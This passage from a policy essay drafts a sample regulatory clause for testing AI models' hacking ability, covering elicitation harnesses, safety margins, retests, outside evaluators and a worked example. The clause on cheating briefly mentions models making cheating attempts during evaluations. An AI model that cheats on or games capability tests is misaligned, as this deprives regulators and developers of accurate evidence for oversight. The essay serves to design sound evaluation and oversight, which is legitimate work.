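A rule could use a frozen test as a floor, just as WADA uses its minimum required performance level for laboratories, with best available elicitation above it. The sample clause below does this for an invented test of hacking ability, in which a model reaches the threshold if it completes 50% of the tasks.

1. **Scope.** The clause covers every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and any other model the regulator designates.
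2. **Minimum elicitation.** The evaluator uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse, keeps its reasoning between steps, lets it write and run code, and allows ten attempts at each task within a published computing budget. A lower score obtained with less than this is not evidence that the model is below the threshold.
3. **Best available elicitation.** The evaluator also tries every harness that the developer sells or uses itself, and any that has been public for at least 30 days. The evaluator picks the best on practice tasks and then runs it on the scored tasks.
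4. **Cheating.** The evaluator reports the score with cheating attempts counted as failures and again with them counted as successes. If the two scores fall on different sides of a line in this clause, the higher one applies until reviewers have settled the disputed attempts.
5. **Margin.** A model that scores from 40% up to 50% has provisionally reached the threshold and needs the same safeguards as one that scores 50%.
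6. **Retests.** The evaluator repeats the test every six months while the model is available, and within 30 days of credible evidence that a new harness adds five points or more. If two retests in a row add less than two points each, the margin for that model shrinks to three points.
7. **Outside evaluator.** The regulator chooses an independent evaluator, who has the same access as the developer's own testers and whose result prevails.
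8. **Consequences.** The developer has 14 days to add safeguards after a model enters the margin or reaches the threshold, and must restrict the model's hacking ability in the meantime. It faces no penalty for the earlier period if its earlier tests complied with this clause.
9. **Revision.** The regulator reviews the tasks and the minimum each year, and publishes a bridging study before changing either.

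Choosing the harness on the practice tasks in the third paragraph, rather than on the scored tasks, avoids an upward bias. Suppose an evaluator runs five equally good harnesses on the scored tasks, and each result scatters around a true 46% with a standard deviation of three points. The highest of the five will average about 49.5%, so taking the best score would put some models over the threshold by luck.

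The ten-point margin should come from the record of earlier retests. If ten earlier models had gained 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 and 15 points in their first six months, a margin of ten would have been wide enough for nine of them. This method requires less of evaluators than Anthropic's first policy, which planned for a "6x scaling buffer" so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Stelling and colleagues still recommend safety margins, because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly.

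An outside evaluator addresses the main weakness of best available elicitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would embed evaluators in companies and give them employee-like access. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could see which harnesses the company's own staff use, but they would be less independent if the company could choose or dismiss them. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve its choice of reviewers for Risk Reports, but a regulator would be further removed from the company than the Trust is.

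Outside evaluators need time as well as access. According to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. He proposes it to slow the automation of AI research, but an outside evaluator who needs a week or two for each test could also use the time to run several tests.

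### A model that crosses the line after release

Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model. At release it scores 41% with the minimum harness and 46% with the best one available. Six months later, a university group publishes a harness that raises the score to 58% without any change to the model.

| Rule | At release | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test, using the minimum harness | 41%, no safeguards | 41%, no safeguards |
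| Best available elicitation, retests "as needed" | 46%, no safeguards unless the developer uses its judgement | 58% and safeguards if the developer retests |
| Safeguards for every model above 10^25 operations | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Combined clause | 46%, provisional, safeguards | 58%, confirmed, safeguards |

The frozen test never detects the change. Best available elicitation detects it only if somebody retests the model, which the developer has a commercial reason to delay. The compute rule protects the public here, but it would impose the same burden on a model that scored 5%. Under the combined clause, the safeguards are already in place when the new harness appears. If no better harness had appeared, and two retests had each added less than two points, the smaller margin would have started at 47%. A model still at 46% would then have left the provisional category after a year.

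The margin can also be too small. A model that scores 38% at release needs no safeguards, and if the same new harness raises its score to 52%, people can misuse the model until the retest. The duty to retest within 30 days of credible evidence, followed by immediate restrictions, limits this period to about a month instead of six. A wider margin would eliminate it but would cover many more models that never reach the threshold.

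Retesting a model helps little once its developer has released the weights, because other people can run their own copies indefinitely and the developer cannot add safeguards to them. The first test of such a model must therefore allow for years of better harnesses and further training by others. The clause should require evaluators to retrain the model themselves, as OpenAI's framework already does, and set a much wider margin.

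### Cost, vagueness and shifting obligations

A developer selling six models would need 12 retests a year. If each takes one or two weeks, they would occupy an evaluation team for 12 to 24 weeks. The regulator could exempt models that score below 20%, since few would gain 30 points from a new harness, which might leave only one or two to retest. More frequent tests would probably be worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The compute figure would exclude most small companies from the clause.

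Developers could reasonably object that nobody knows what "best available" means on a given day. European water law has the same problem when it requires countries to use the best techniques that don't entail excessive costs. The sample clause reduces the problem by listing the harnesses that count and setting a date by which they must have been public, so a developer can check the list before a test. Someone must still judge, for example, whether a slightly modified harness counts as a new one, but the outside evaluator does this instead of the developer, which has money at stake.

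The objection that obligations would keep shifting is harder to answer, because a company could comply fully at release and still face new duties six months later. A security firm that uses the company's model to look for flaws in its clients' systems could also lose access at short notice. Exemptions for trusted users, which Anthropic's protections already include, would help. The margin also gives the developer a warning, since a model that scores 46% is already under safeguards and its customers know why.

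Developers' own frameworks haven't been very stable either. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the sample clause, the threshold stays at 50% and the dates of the regular retests are known in advance. The evidence about a particular model can still change, and a developer that learns its model can break into well-protected systems should have to act on that, even if it finds out late.
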